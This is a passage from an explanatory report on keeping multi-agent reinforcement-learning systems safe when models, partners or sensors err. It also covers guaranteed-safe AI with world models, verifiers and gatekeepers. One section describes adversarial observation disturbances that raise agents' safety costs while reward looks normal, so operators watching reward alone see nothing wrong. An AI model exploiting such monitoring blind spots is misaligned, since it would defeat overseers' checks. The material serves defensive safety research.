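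Optimisation can make this term larger by steering agents towards places where the model is too optimistic. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that trains mostly in the main corridor, then finds that a rarely used shortcut would bring more reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the data don't include the forklifts that drive there.

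Data can cover every action of every agent and still miss some combinations of those actions. Two cars may each have crossed a junction hundreds of times without ever crossing together, so their records contain nothing about a collision. With ten agents and five actions each, a million observations of one state would leave at least 89% of the joint actions untried.

When a hazard is missing from the costs, the calculations can't reveal it. Suppose the designer hasn't realised that the platform at site A can't safely carry both robots. The robots are on it together in 6% of steps at (1/4, 1/4), in 9% at (0.3, 0.3) and in 25% at the centre, so each increase in the margin for inspections at A makes the hidden danger more frequent. The simulation lemma doesn't help either, because if the model gives a cost of 0 to steps that really cost 1, the error bound is 100, the entire scale.

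A margin acts like a stricter limit, so it helps when the specified limit is slightly too lax. For example, the policy (0.3, 0.3) satisfies any floor at A up to 0.18. But a margin is a poor substitute for the right kind of limit, because single runs can fall below the floor even at the centre.

### Guarding against a set of models

The usual remedy for wrong probabilities is to replace the single model with an *uncertainty set*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as the set of all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. In a *robust constrained problem*, the designer looks for the policy π with the highest worst-case reward that satisfies every limit under every model P in the set U:

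maximise over π the lowest J(π, P) for P in U, subject to C(π, P) ≤ d for every P in U

where J is the expected reward, C the expected cost and d its limit.

Suppose up to a fraction f of the inspections at either site may fail. The best product policy that guards against this is p = q = 1/(4√(1−f)), or its mirror image.

| Failures guarded against | Best p = q | Modelled reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.250 | 1.25 |
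| up to 20% | 0.280 | 1.19 |
| up to 50% | 0.354 | 1.09 |
| up to 75% | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| more than 75% | none | no feasible policy |

Guarding against a set of possible models lowers the reward, and if the set is too large, no policy is feasible. The protection also doesn't extend beyond the set, and the policy that guards against failures of up to 20% is already unsafe at 21%.

Accounting for errors in the model also makes computation harder. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, study a single agent with a *rectangular* uncertainty set, in which the worst probabilities can occur independently for each state and action. Without this simplification, the problem is NP-hard even if there are no constraints. But a rectangular set can be too pessimistic. For instance, if the friction of one floor determines all the probabilities, the set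 also includes combinations that no single friction value could produce.

In a robust problem without constraints, a policy that looks only at the current state can be optimal. Ganguly and Ghosh prove that this can fail when there is a safety requirement, because the best final action may depend on how much of the required score the agent has already collected. They also give a policy that exactly meets its requirement if the worst-case model is fixed before a run, but violates it if the model can change during the run in response to events.

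Their algorithm guards against a model that changes during the run. It expands the agent's state to include the score still needed, then solves a small linear programme in each enlarged state. They prove that it misses the requirement by at most ε and earns nearly as much, in the worst case, as any policy that meets the requirement in every possible run. Meeting the requirement in every run is stricter than meeting it on average, so the algorithm may fall short of the best policy for the original robust problem.

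Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows as

|S| |A| H⁵ / ε²

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and H is the length of a run. Doubling the length multiplies the bound by 32. A central controller could use the method for a team, but |A| would then be the number of joint actions.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* avoids Lagrange multipliers because robust problems can have a duality gap. Its algorithm works like Chen and colleagues' direct method, but uses worst-case values of the safety scores and the reward. For one agent and under certain conditions, it converges to a nearly optimal policy that is safe in the worst case. In a grid-world test, a version that ignored model errors could violate the worst-case limits. A drawback is that the algorithm must recompute the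 worst case after every policy change.

Another approach is to choose the set so that the robust problem is easier to solve. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) uses sets bounded by linear and certain quadratic conditions, for which the problem has an exact reformulation. According to the paper, policies that stay the same over time can then do worse than policies that change.

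### Robust games

In a *robust Markov game*, each agent tries to do well under the worst model in its own uncertainty set. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) defines a robust Nash equilibrium as a joint policy in which no agent can raise its worst-case value by changing its policy alone. If the sets differ, even agents with the same reward can disagree about which joint policy is better, as robots might if they plan for failures at different sites. A change that raises one agent's worst-case value may then lower another's, so the usual proof that agents taking turns to improve their policies must eventually stop may not hold.

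Robust games need a lot of data. In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, Gai and Shi (2026) develop algorithms whose data needs don't grow exponentially with the number of agents, even when there are infinitely many states. Their results require values that are linear in known features of the situation, and uncertainty sets based on total variation distance, which is half of e, the total absolute difference in the simulation lemma. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, Roch and Wang (2025) prove that an equilibrium exists when agents care about their long-run average reward, and give two algorithms that provably converge.

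The methods in these papers protect the agents' rewards but don't impose separate safety limits. Much less research addresses multiple agents, model errors and constraints together. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* credits He and colleagues (2023) with the first method to combine robustness and constraints for a real-world multi-agent problem, repositioning electric vehicles. It describes many topics in the area as unexplored. A robust equilibrium, like an ordinary one, can be far from the team's best policy.

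### Robust invariant sets

When constraints must hold at every step, the counterpart of a robust constrained problem is a *robust controlled invariant set*. From every state in this set, some joint action keeps the team inside the set under every disturbance the designer allows for.

Suppose the car may slide up to half a metre further than planned at every step in which it moves. From a speed of 4, it may need 3.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 7.5 metres to stop instead of 6, so the highest safe speed at 6 metres from the wall drops from 4 to 3. The guarantee holds only for slides of up to half a metre. If the car can slide 0.6 metres per step, it may need 7.8 metres to stop from a speed of 4, and a car that starts to brake 7.5 metres from the wall can hit it.

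The computation grows too, because a program has to check every joint action against every disturbance. Li and Azizan cite an algorithm that converges to the largest robust invariant set, but only for a single agent. If agents search one at a time, they might wrongly exclude states they could keep safe together, as on the ramp.

### From simulation to hardware

Robot designers often prepare for simulator errors with *domain randomisation*, which varies properties such as friction and mass at random during training so that the policy has to work in many simulated worlds. But a policy that satisfies a limit on average over these worlds may still violate it in the real one. Suppose the robots train with failure rates at A spread evenly between 0% and 40%. The policy p = q = 0.28 just meets the floor on average, but if the real rate is 40%, A's score is only 0.094.

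*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost. At each step, several versions of the simulator predict the next state, and the penalty is a multiple of how much their predictions differ. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations in which the predictions differ. If the penalty is always at least as large as the possible effect of the model's error, the policy provably satisfies the real limit.

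The SPiDR paper trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot. With ordinary domain randomisation, the policies met their cost limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on both machines. The policies trained with SPiDR stayed within the limits. On the car they also earned more reward, because they drove more slowly and overshot the target less often.

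The extra computation was small. Eight simulators were enough in the tests, and training on a task with camera images took 33 minutes instead of 30. The main drawback is that the agent may avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

The proof depends on a penalty that nobody can calculate exactly without knowing the real environment. Disagreement among simulators is a useful substitute only for properties that the designer has varied. If every simulator leaves out the forklifts, they all show a clear shortcut, so the penalty there is zero. The method of As and colleagues also assumes that the simulator's cost function is correct, so it can't reveal a hazard missing from that function.

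### Updating a guarantee with real data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) studies how to replace a safe policy with a better one when the simulator may be badly wrong. Its method, Dejavu, keeps the old policy running and tests the new one on the old policy's data, giving more weight to events that the new policy would make more likely.

Suppose the two robots currently use (1/2, 1/2) and consider switching to (0.3, 0.3). The chance that both go to A would fall from 0.25 to 0.09 per step, so each recorded joint visit to A gets a weight of 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. If a fraction f of the inspections fails, the weighted records give a score of 0.18(1 − f), which is what the new policy would achieve. The robots can therefore learn whether the new policy is safe without trying it, even though the model doesn't include failures.

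Dejavu uses these weighted records to calculate an upper confidence bound on the new policy's expected cost. The bound is valid at every sample size, so the program can check it after each batch of data, keeping the old policy unless the bound falls below the limit and switching as soon as it does.

A long series of such tests would eventually approve an unsafe policy if each had the same error rate. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total risk among them. In the basic scheme the first test gets half of it, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the total. When a test approves a policy, Dejavu reassigns that test's share to later ones. Tangri and Calliess prove that the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays below the total risk plus the chance that the first policy was unsafe, however many updates follow.

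A poor simulator can't invalidate this guarantee, but it makes testing more expensive. The slack that a new policy is certain to have is roughly

real limit − limit used in simulation − error bound from the simulation lemma

With a real limit of 10, a simulated limit of 4 and an error bound of 4.95, the slack is at least 1.05. (Tangri and Calliess average the model's error over the situations the policy visits in simulation, and also allow for errors in the starting state and for finite runs.) When random variation in the costs dominates, halving the slack can require four times as much data. As the slack approaches zero, the expected amount of data needed grows without limit. Optimisation therefore also makes a policy harder to test. Even if no inspection ever failed, the robots could not expect any finite amount of data to confirm that (1/4, 1/4) is safe.

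Dejavu met its safety guarantee in three benchmarks, with 20 training runs each and a second simulator standing in for the real environment. It got more reward than SPiDR and an older statistical method, which were also safe. A method that learned directly in the second simulator got the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the safety limit. Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps in the second simulator on two of the benchmarks and 1 million on the third, while SPiDR used none.

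The weights can grow quickly with the number of agents. If ten agents each make some action 10% more likely, the weight of their joint action is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Over ten steps the weight can exceed 13,000, and a few rare runs then dominate the estimate. The theory requires a known limit on these weights, and the amount of data needed can grow with that limit.

The guarantee also has limits, which come from its assumptions rather than from a set of transition probabilities. Tangri and Calliess assume that the recorded costs include every relevant harm, that runs are independent, and that the environment doesn't change. The last assumption also rules out changes in the behaviour of agents outside the team.

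### Checks while the agents run

A runtime check can catch errors that nobody found before deployment, provided it measures the right thing and a safe response is still available. *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (Smith, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) uses such a check to handle delayed messages between cars. The researchers measured the delays on model cars, trained the driving policies with simulated delays, and added a safety filter based on control barrier functions. The filter uses wider margins to allow for outdated information and triggers an emergency stop if it finds no safe action.

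With a wider margin, the two robots that must stay 1 metre apart have to approach each other more slowly. When they are 3 metres apart, their filter lets them approach at up to 1 metre per second. If the latest message is 0.2 seconds old and the other robot can move at 1 metre per second, that robot may be 0.2 metres closer than reported. The filter therefore has to use a distance of 2.8 metres, which lowers the limit to 0.9 metres per second.

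Smith and colleagues tested the cars, at one-tenth of full size, on two small tracks. The numbers of collisions were the same on both:

| Method | No obstacles | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with delays, and a safety filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety filter, but no training with delays | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| No safety filter | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Domain randomisation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In simulation, with a fixed delay of two steps, there were 2 collisions over 50 test runs with the filter and 42 without it. The two collisions with the filter show that its formal guarantee did not fully cover the simulated cars. Cars trained for delays that varied between zero and five steps had no collisions, but robustness to a range of delays reduced performance. One version earned a return of 140, compared with 162 for cars trained for a fixed delay of five steps, which had one collision.

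Messages on the test tracks took 10 to 20 milliseconds to arrive. Smith and colleagues expect delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds in real vehicle networks, so they trained with longer delays, but the hardware tests don't cover that range.

For average-cost constraints, a runtime check can also come too late, because evidence accumulates slowly. At (0.3, 0.3), the model predicts successful inspections at A in 9% of steps. If 40% of inspections fail, the rate drops to 5.4%, below the required 6.25%. A monitor needs about 550 steps to distinguish 9% from 5.4% with a 5% chance of error either way, and site A gets too few successful inspections throughout that time.

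Delgrange proposes that agents keep comparing their model with reality as they learn. If the estimated margin became too small, the system would reject risky updates and collect more data. It would accept a new policy only if the policy was an improvement under every model that still fitted the data. The proposal is a research agenda without experiments. Existing methods of this kind need large amounts of data and don't scale to general problems.

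The system could mark the warehouse shortcut as uncertified simply for lack of data, and the robot would then take the longer route even if no one had thought of forklifts. The same check would not protect the robots on the overloaded platform, because they visit it regularly and their data about it look complete.

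## What happens to the guarantee when the other agents change?

A guarantee can stop holding even if the model of the physical world is exactly right. For each agent, the other agents are part of the environment. When one of them gets new software, keeps learning or misreads a sensor, the rest face different transition probabilities and costs. A proof for the old joint policy does not cover the new one.

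### Two safe teams can make an unsafe one

Suppose a company runs two pairs of inspecting robots. One pair uses (1/6, 3/8) and the other uses (3/8, 1/6), and both policies are safe equilibria. Then one robot in each pair breaks down, and the company pairs the two working robots.

| Pair | Policy | Score at A (floor 0.125) | Score at B (floor 0.125) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | (1/6, 3/8) | 0.125 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
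| Second pair | (3/8, 1/6) | 0.125 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| Robot 1 from the first, robot 2 from the second | (1/6, 1/6) | 0.056 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Robot 1 from the second, robot 2 from the first | (3/8, 3/8) | 0.281 | 0.78 | 1.06 |

In each original pair, one robot went to A often enough to make up for the other. If the two robots that rarely go to A are paired, A's score falls to less than half its floor. The reward rises to 1.44, so the problem can't be detected from the reward.

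The same problem affects any two equilibria on the arc along A's floor. The product pq is 1/16 everywhere on the arc, so the equilibrium with the lower p has the higher q. Combining the lower p with the lower q therefore gives a product below 1/16.

Robots that share a random signal can fail even more completely. Suppose one pair goes to A when a shared coin lands heads and to B when it lands tails, while another pair does the opposite. Each pair earns 2 and scores 1 at both sites. If we paired one robot from each, they would never meet, so the reward and both scores would be zero.

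A partner can also break the limit without being replaced. If robot 2 drifts from 1/4 to 1/5 while robot 1 stays at 1/4, A's score drops to 0.1. Robot 1 could repair this by moving to 0.3125, but only if it noticed the change. How much drift the pair can absorb depends on robot 1's own policy:

| Robot 1's probability of going to A | Values of robot 2's probability that keep the pair safe |
|---|---|
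| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.917 |
| 0.3 | 0.208 to 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 to 0.875 |
| 0.933 | 0.067 only |

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, study teams that keep a library of joint policies for different tasks. When a new task arrives, each agent recombines these policies by choosing the action with the highest predicted value across its own part of the library. For a single agent, this rule never does worse than the best policy in the library. Zhao and Li prove that a team using it can do worse than every joint policy in its library, even if each agent's reward depends only on its own action. Each stored value is a prediction for the case where teammates keep following the old joint policy, but the teammates are recombining policies too.

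In one test, two agents gathered reward for 40 steps in a shared region of a small grid. Zhao and Li varied the chance that the agents collided when both headed for the same cell.

| Chance of collision at the same cell | Collision rate, agents choose separately | Return, agents choose separately | Return, whole team switches together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 38.8 | 31.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 30.0 | 31.4 |
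| 0.5 | 0.225 | 21.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 0.369 | 7.1 | 31.2 |

When the agents worked in separate regions, choosing separately caused no collisions and earned about 38, compared with about 23 for switching together. Recombination is therefore dangerous only to the extent that the agents affect one another.

Zhao and Li also prove that a team that always switches together to one joint policy does at least as well as every policy in the library. This is what they mean by "safe", but such a team can still exceed a cost limit that each policy meets on its own. Suppose the limit is 1 per run and two joint policies each cost 1, one in the first half of the run and the other in the second. A team that switches from the first policy to the second at half-time incurs both costs, for a total of 2.

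### What an equilibrium covers

At an equilibrium, no agent can safely gain by changing its policy alone, which removes one reason to change, but the team can still become unsafe in several other ways.

An agent may ignore the shared constraint. At (1/4, 1/4), robot 1 could go to B every time, which would raise the reward from 1.25 to 1.5 and cut A's score to zero. The definition of equilibrium excludes this policy because it is infeasible, but does not prevent the robot from choosing it. If an update left the floors out of robot 1's objective, the robot would adopt this policy as soon as it retrained.

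Agents may also change together. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a game in which everyone earns 1 if all choose 0. If exactly two players choose 1, those two earn 2 and the rest get nothing. No player gains by switching alone, but any pair can gain by switching together, at the expense of the others.

Even an equilibrium that withstands every coalition can be fragile. In Halpern's second example, everyone at a bargaining table gets 2 if all stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group gains by leaving, yet one player who leaves by mistake cuts the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0. Halpern therefore distinguishes *k-resilient* equilibria, in which no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, from *t-immune* equilibria, in which up to t players can do anything without hurting the rest.

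Safety under a shared limit needs something like immunity, because a change by one agent can break the limit whether or not that agent gains from it. The two robots have no immune policy, because if one always goes to B, A's score is zero whatever the other does.

Halpern notes that equilibria with both properties don't exist in every game, though a trusted mediator can sometimes make them possible. Players can replace the mediator by talking among themselves, even if they don't know one another's payoffs, as long as there are more than 3k + 3t of them. To tolerate one self-interested deviator (k = 1) and one faulty player (t = 1), this method needs at least seven players.

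Checking agents one at a time does not solve the problem either. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together even when neither could reach it alone. The smallest example has three capabilities, and the third requires both of the others. If each agent has one of the first two, each passes a separate check, but together they can reach the third.

### Disturbed observations

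An agent's behaviour can change while its software stays the same, because its sensors give it a false picture. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much harm this can do when it affects only some members of a team. If m agents receive observations that are wrong by at most ε, the added safety cost from a one-step disturbance is at most

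2m²εLK ( u + γ/(1−γ) )

where L measures how strongly the policies react to a change in observation, K limits one agent's influence on the safety cost, and u is the highest chance that any joint action leads directly to an unsafe state. Doubling the size of the disturbance doubles this bound, and doubling the number of affected agents quadruples it. If the disturbance lasts for the whole run, the bound gains another term that grows with m³ε².

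The formula gives the worst possible growth and can be far above the real cost. With γ = 0.99, L = K = 1, three affected agents and ε = 0.06, the one-step bound is about 107 and the whole-run bound allows an increase of more than 390,000.

Zhu and colleagues also measured costs on a simulated robot hand that six agents control together. They tested the two methods of Gu and colleagues, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and two methods that learn from stored experience. The table gives the highest average cost per run with ε = 0.06.

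| Method | No disturbance | One agent affected | Two agents affected | Three agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 21.5 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 50.1 |

The costs rose with each additional affected agent, but more slowly than the square of their number. For MACPO, the increases over the undisturbed cost were about 40, 60 and 64. In all these cases the average reward was at least as high as normal, so an operator who monitored only reward would have seen nothing wrong.

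These figures are for a deliberate attacker with full access to the agents' policies. Random errors of the same size left MAPPO-Lagrangian's safety cost at zero, but when they affected three agents, they raised MACPO's to 128.8, nearly as much as the deliberate disturbances did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that operators compare predicted with observed safety costs, and that designers train agents to withstand disturbances to several observations at once.

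### Best for the environment a policy has created

Other agents often change in response to an agent's own policy. Machine learning has a theory of such feedback, first developed for predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a loan applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

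A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the environment that its own use has produced. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would give a better result when each is judged in the environment that its own use would produce.

A simplified version of their coin example shows the difference. A forecaster announces that a coin will land heads with probability 1/2 + θ, and the announcement shifts the true probability to 1/2 + 0.2 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time and the forecaster has no reason to revise it. A forecast of about 83% overstates the true probability of about 77%, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

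For the two robots, (1/6, 3/8) is stable in this sense. With robot 2 at 3/8, robot 1's best safe choice is 1/6, and retraining either robot would change nothing. Now suppose robot 2 always adjusts to its best safe reply. If robot 1 moves from 1/6 to 1/4, the reward first falls from 1.17 to 1.125. Robot 2 then moves to 1/4 too, and the reward rises to 1.25. This is the best product policy, and robot 1 finds it only by accounting for how robot 2 will respond.

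Although the final policy is safe, robot 2 has to adjust in time. From (3/8, 1/6), robot 1 would also move to 1/4, but A's score would drop to an unsafe 0.083 until robot 2 adjusted.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the environment reacts only mildly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to settle, as happens with the robots when both reply at once. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to several learners, such as map services whose forecasts jointly determine how long each road takes. Under similar conditions, services that keep retraining reach a stable equilibrium. This differs from a Nash equilibrium, which takes each service's own influence into account, and the paper's methods for finding a Nash equilibrium need stronger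 conditions on the game.

Stability is also easier to check than optimality. As the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains, current data generally don't show how the environment would respond to a model nobody has deployed. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that earlier extensions to reinforcement learning all aimed only for stable policies, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal policy.

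Learning agents can reach a form of stability even when the environment reacts abruptly, if they can draw a policy at random for each run. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) establishes this for predictions. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that for agents that act over many steps, whether this stability is possible depends on which deviations a policy must withstand.

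In one of Mandal's examples, an agent has to pass two doors and can go left or right at each. Before each run, an opponent randomly picks one side to be safe at both doors. Going the other way at a door ends the run half the time. An agent that chooses at random at each door gets through with probability (3/4)², or 56.25%. Always going left at just one door doesn't help, because the gain when left is safe cancels the loss when it isn't. But always going left at both doors succeeds in every run when left is safe and in a quarter of the rest, or 62.5% on average. The random policy is therefore *locally stable* but not *globally stable*.

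Even the 62.5% assumes that the opponent would keep picking sides at random. If the opponent noticed and always made the right side safe, the agent would get through only 25% of the time. A stability test scores each alternative policy in the environment that the current policy has created, even though switching would change that environment.

Mandal proves that several agents can always approach local stability, however abruptly the environment reacts to them. The result applies to a joint random draw from the policies they used while learning, so the agents need a way to share the draw. Global stability needs more structure, and Mandal obtains it approximately for potential games in which the potential function changes only gradually with the agents' policies. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) had already proved that several independent learning algorithms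 converge in such games. These theorems concern rewards and losses, so they don't rule out a partner whose response to a stable policy leaves the reward unchanged but breaks a safety limit.

### Training with varied partners

Designers can prepare an agent for change by training it with many different partners. Agents that train only with copies of themselves may settle on arbitrary conventions, as did the pairs that read the same coin in opposite ways.

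The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, cite work on a card game in which agents that won every game with their usual partners could lose every game with new ones. In their own experiment, two observers helped two drones see the targets they were chasing. Agents trained with rotating partners averaged a reward of 174.5 with an unfamiliar teammate, compared with 129.4 for agents trained with fixed partners. Results varied so much between runs that LeRoy and Kolb do not consider the difference statistically significant. The agents with fixed partners had earned 125.1 with their usual team, so a new teammate did not visibly lower their reward. Rotation also took three times as many training steps in total.

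*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated cars. Policies from five separate training runs performed about as well with one another as with copies of themselves. But all five came from the same training method, so they may have been more alike than cars from different manufacturers would be. Both studies measured performance rather than compliance with a safety limit.

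As with domain randomisation, training with varied partners can hide a violation in an average. Suppose robot 1 trains with partners that go to A with probability 0.2 or 0.4, equally often. If robot 1 goes to A with probability 0.208, A's score just meets the floor on average, but with the 0.2 partners it is 0.083, which is below the floor. To be safe with both kinds, robot 1 has to go to A with probability at least 0.3125, which lowers its average reward from 1.23 to 1.15.

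### Preparing for the worst partner

A stricter approach requires the constraint to hold against every policy the other agents might adopt. Robust equilibria, as Gai and Shi define them, don't meet this requirement because each agent guards against the worst transition probabilities while the other agents' policies stay fixed.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) treats everything outside the agent's control as an opponent that may react to the agent's policy, like a driver who speeds up to block a merging car. The agent maximises its worst-case reward while keeping its worst-case safety score above a required minimum.

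As with uncertain models, the opponent that is worst for the reward may not be worst for safety. Suppose robot 1 goes to A with probability 0.3 and its partner may go to A with any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The reward is lowest, at 0.76, when the partner chooses 0.8, but A's score is lowest, at 0.12, when it chooses 0.2. The usual penalty method uses a single opponent for both reward and safety, so Ganguly and colleagues instead use a large fixed penalty that applies only when the safety score is too low.

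They prove that, under certain conditions, the average violation per run shrinks towards zero as learning continues. The bound allows violations during learning and grows exponentially with the length of a run. In two small simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and holding a pendulum upright, their method kept costs within the limit while an opponent disturbed the motion. A robust method without constraints exceeded the limit in both. The constrained method earned slightly more reward on the cart and less on the pendulum.

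Worst-case planning works only if the range of possible partners is narrow enough. If robot 2 may choose anything from 0.2 to 0.8, robot 1 is safe between 0.3125 and 0.6875. If robot 2's range is 0.125 to 0.875, robot 1 is safe only at 0.5, and if the range is any wider, robot 1 has no safe choice. At 0.5, robot 1 gets a reward of 1 whatever robot 2 does, which is a fifth less than the best product policy's reward.

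### Promises and fresh certification

Agents can narrow the range themselves by committing to limits on their policies. Suppose each robot commits to keeping its probability of going to A between 1/4 and 3/4. Then pq and (1−p)(1−q) are both at least 1/16, so every combination of permitted policies is safe. A company could replace either robot with any other that keeps to these limits, without checking the new pair.

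This promise does not lower the best achievable reward, because both of the best product policies satisfy it. It also removes the worst equilibria. Each robot's permitted range no longer depends on the other's choice, so the tips of the lens and most of the arcs are no longer equilibria. Only (1/4, 1/4), (3/4, 3/4) and the centre remain, and the lowest reward at any equilibrium rises from 1/4 to 1. A new partner can still reduce performance. Pairing robot 1 from (1/4, 1/4) with robot 2 from (3/4, 3/4) would be safe but earn only 0.75.

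The contracts of Adalat and colleagues apply the same idea to rules that must hold at every step, with a shield that keeps each agent to its promise. This enforcement matters because a monitor that only detects broken promises may do so too late to help. If a holder steps off its plate while the runner is beyond the door, the monitor detects the broken promise at once, but the runner has already lost its way back. Promises about probabilities are slow to check from outside. To tell whether a partner goes to A 25% or 20% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way, a robot would have to watch about 750 choices. A check inside the partner's own software could read the probability directly.

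Without promises, somebody has to certify the whole team again after each change. Adalat and colleagues mention *dynamic shields*, which split, merge and recompute themselves as the group of interacting agents changes. Certifying every possible team in advance quickly becomes impractical, because ten agents with two software versions each can form 1,024 teams. A contract requires only 20 checks, one for each version of each agent.

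The certificate also has to cover the changeover. Suppose a pair moves from (1/6, 3/8) to (3/8, 1/6). If robot 1 updates first, the pair passes through (3/8, 3/8), which is safe. If robot 2 updates first, the pair passes through (1/6, 1/6), and site A gets too few inspections until robot 1 updates.

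## How far does this carry over to advanced AI agents?

The guarantees for robots depend on an explicit model of the environment, a measurable cost, a known set of agents and a policy that a program can check. Many newer agents are built on *language models*, neural networks trained on large amounts of text. These agents read instructions in ordinary language and act by writing messages, running code or using other software. They usually lack some of what the guarantees need.

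| Part of the guarantee | Two inspecting robots | Agents built on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Environment model | one state and two probabilities | exact for a test that runs entirely in software, missing for the internet and the people who use it |
| Measurable cost | steps without an inspection | available for some harms, such as missed diagnoses in labelled records, but not for vague ones such as misleading advice |
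| Known set of agents | always two | known if one developer assembles the team, unknown if strangers' agents share a calendar |
| Checkable policy | the numbers p and q | a huge network whose behaviour depends on everything it has read; tests can sample this behaviour but not cover it |

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made the most ambitious proposal for supplying the missing parts. Their design has three components:

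- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. This is the environment model on a larger scale.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of harm.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it fails.

The AI system can remain a black box. A *gatekeeper* between the system and the world lets an output through only if it comes with a valid proof. Checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one. The gatekeeper works like a robot team's shield, but its model covers far more of the world.

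Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each component. World models range from a trained black-box simulator, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. Ordinary safety testing is in the lower half of that scale, because it can find failures but can't bound how many it has missed.

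The world model can account for people by specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must then check every behaviour in the set. A model that allows people to do almost anything is easy to get right, but it may leave the AI system with no useful action that is provably safe, just as robot 1 had no safe choice when its partner's range was too wide.

The proposal also allows for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. One remedy is to approve the system for a short period and shut it down afterwards unless the verifier approves it again.

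### What has happened since 2024

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set up a programme directed by Dalrymple to develop this approach. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

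In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund its own machine-learning teams because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

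The programme is due to end in 2027 and has made cybersecurity its first application. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Verified software from HACMS, an earlier American defence research programme, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Energy, transport and medical devices are later goals. ARIA also wants its tools to support multi-agent systems that people can audit.

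Ammann expects that as AI systems get better at finding proofs, safety will increasingly depend on the specification and the assumptions, which people have to check. Improving the verifier therefore leaves the world model as the harder problem.

Researchers increasingly learn world models from data, but accurate predictions alone don't make them safe to rely on. Yu's (2026) survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, traces how errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, action and feedback, and then persist when the model is updated. Delgrange proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a program can analyse, and cites methods that measure the error this simplification introduces. The measured error could be used directly in the simulation lemma, but it would describe only situations similar to those in the data.

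### Could a model of society be accurate enough?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, engineers verified that bugs would not make the landing software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

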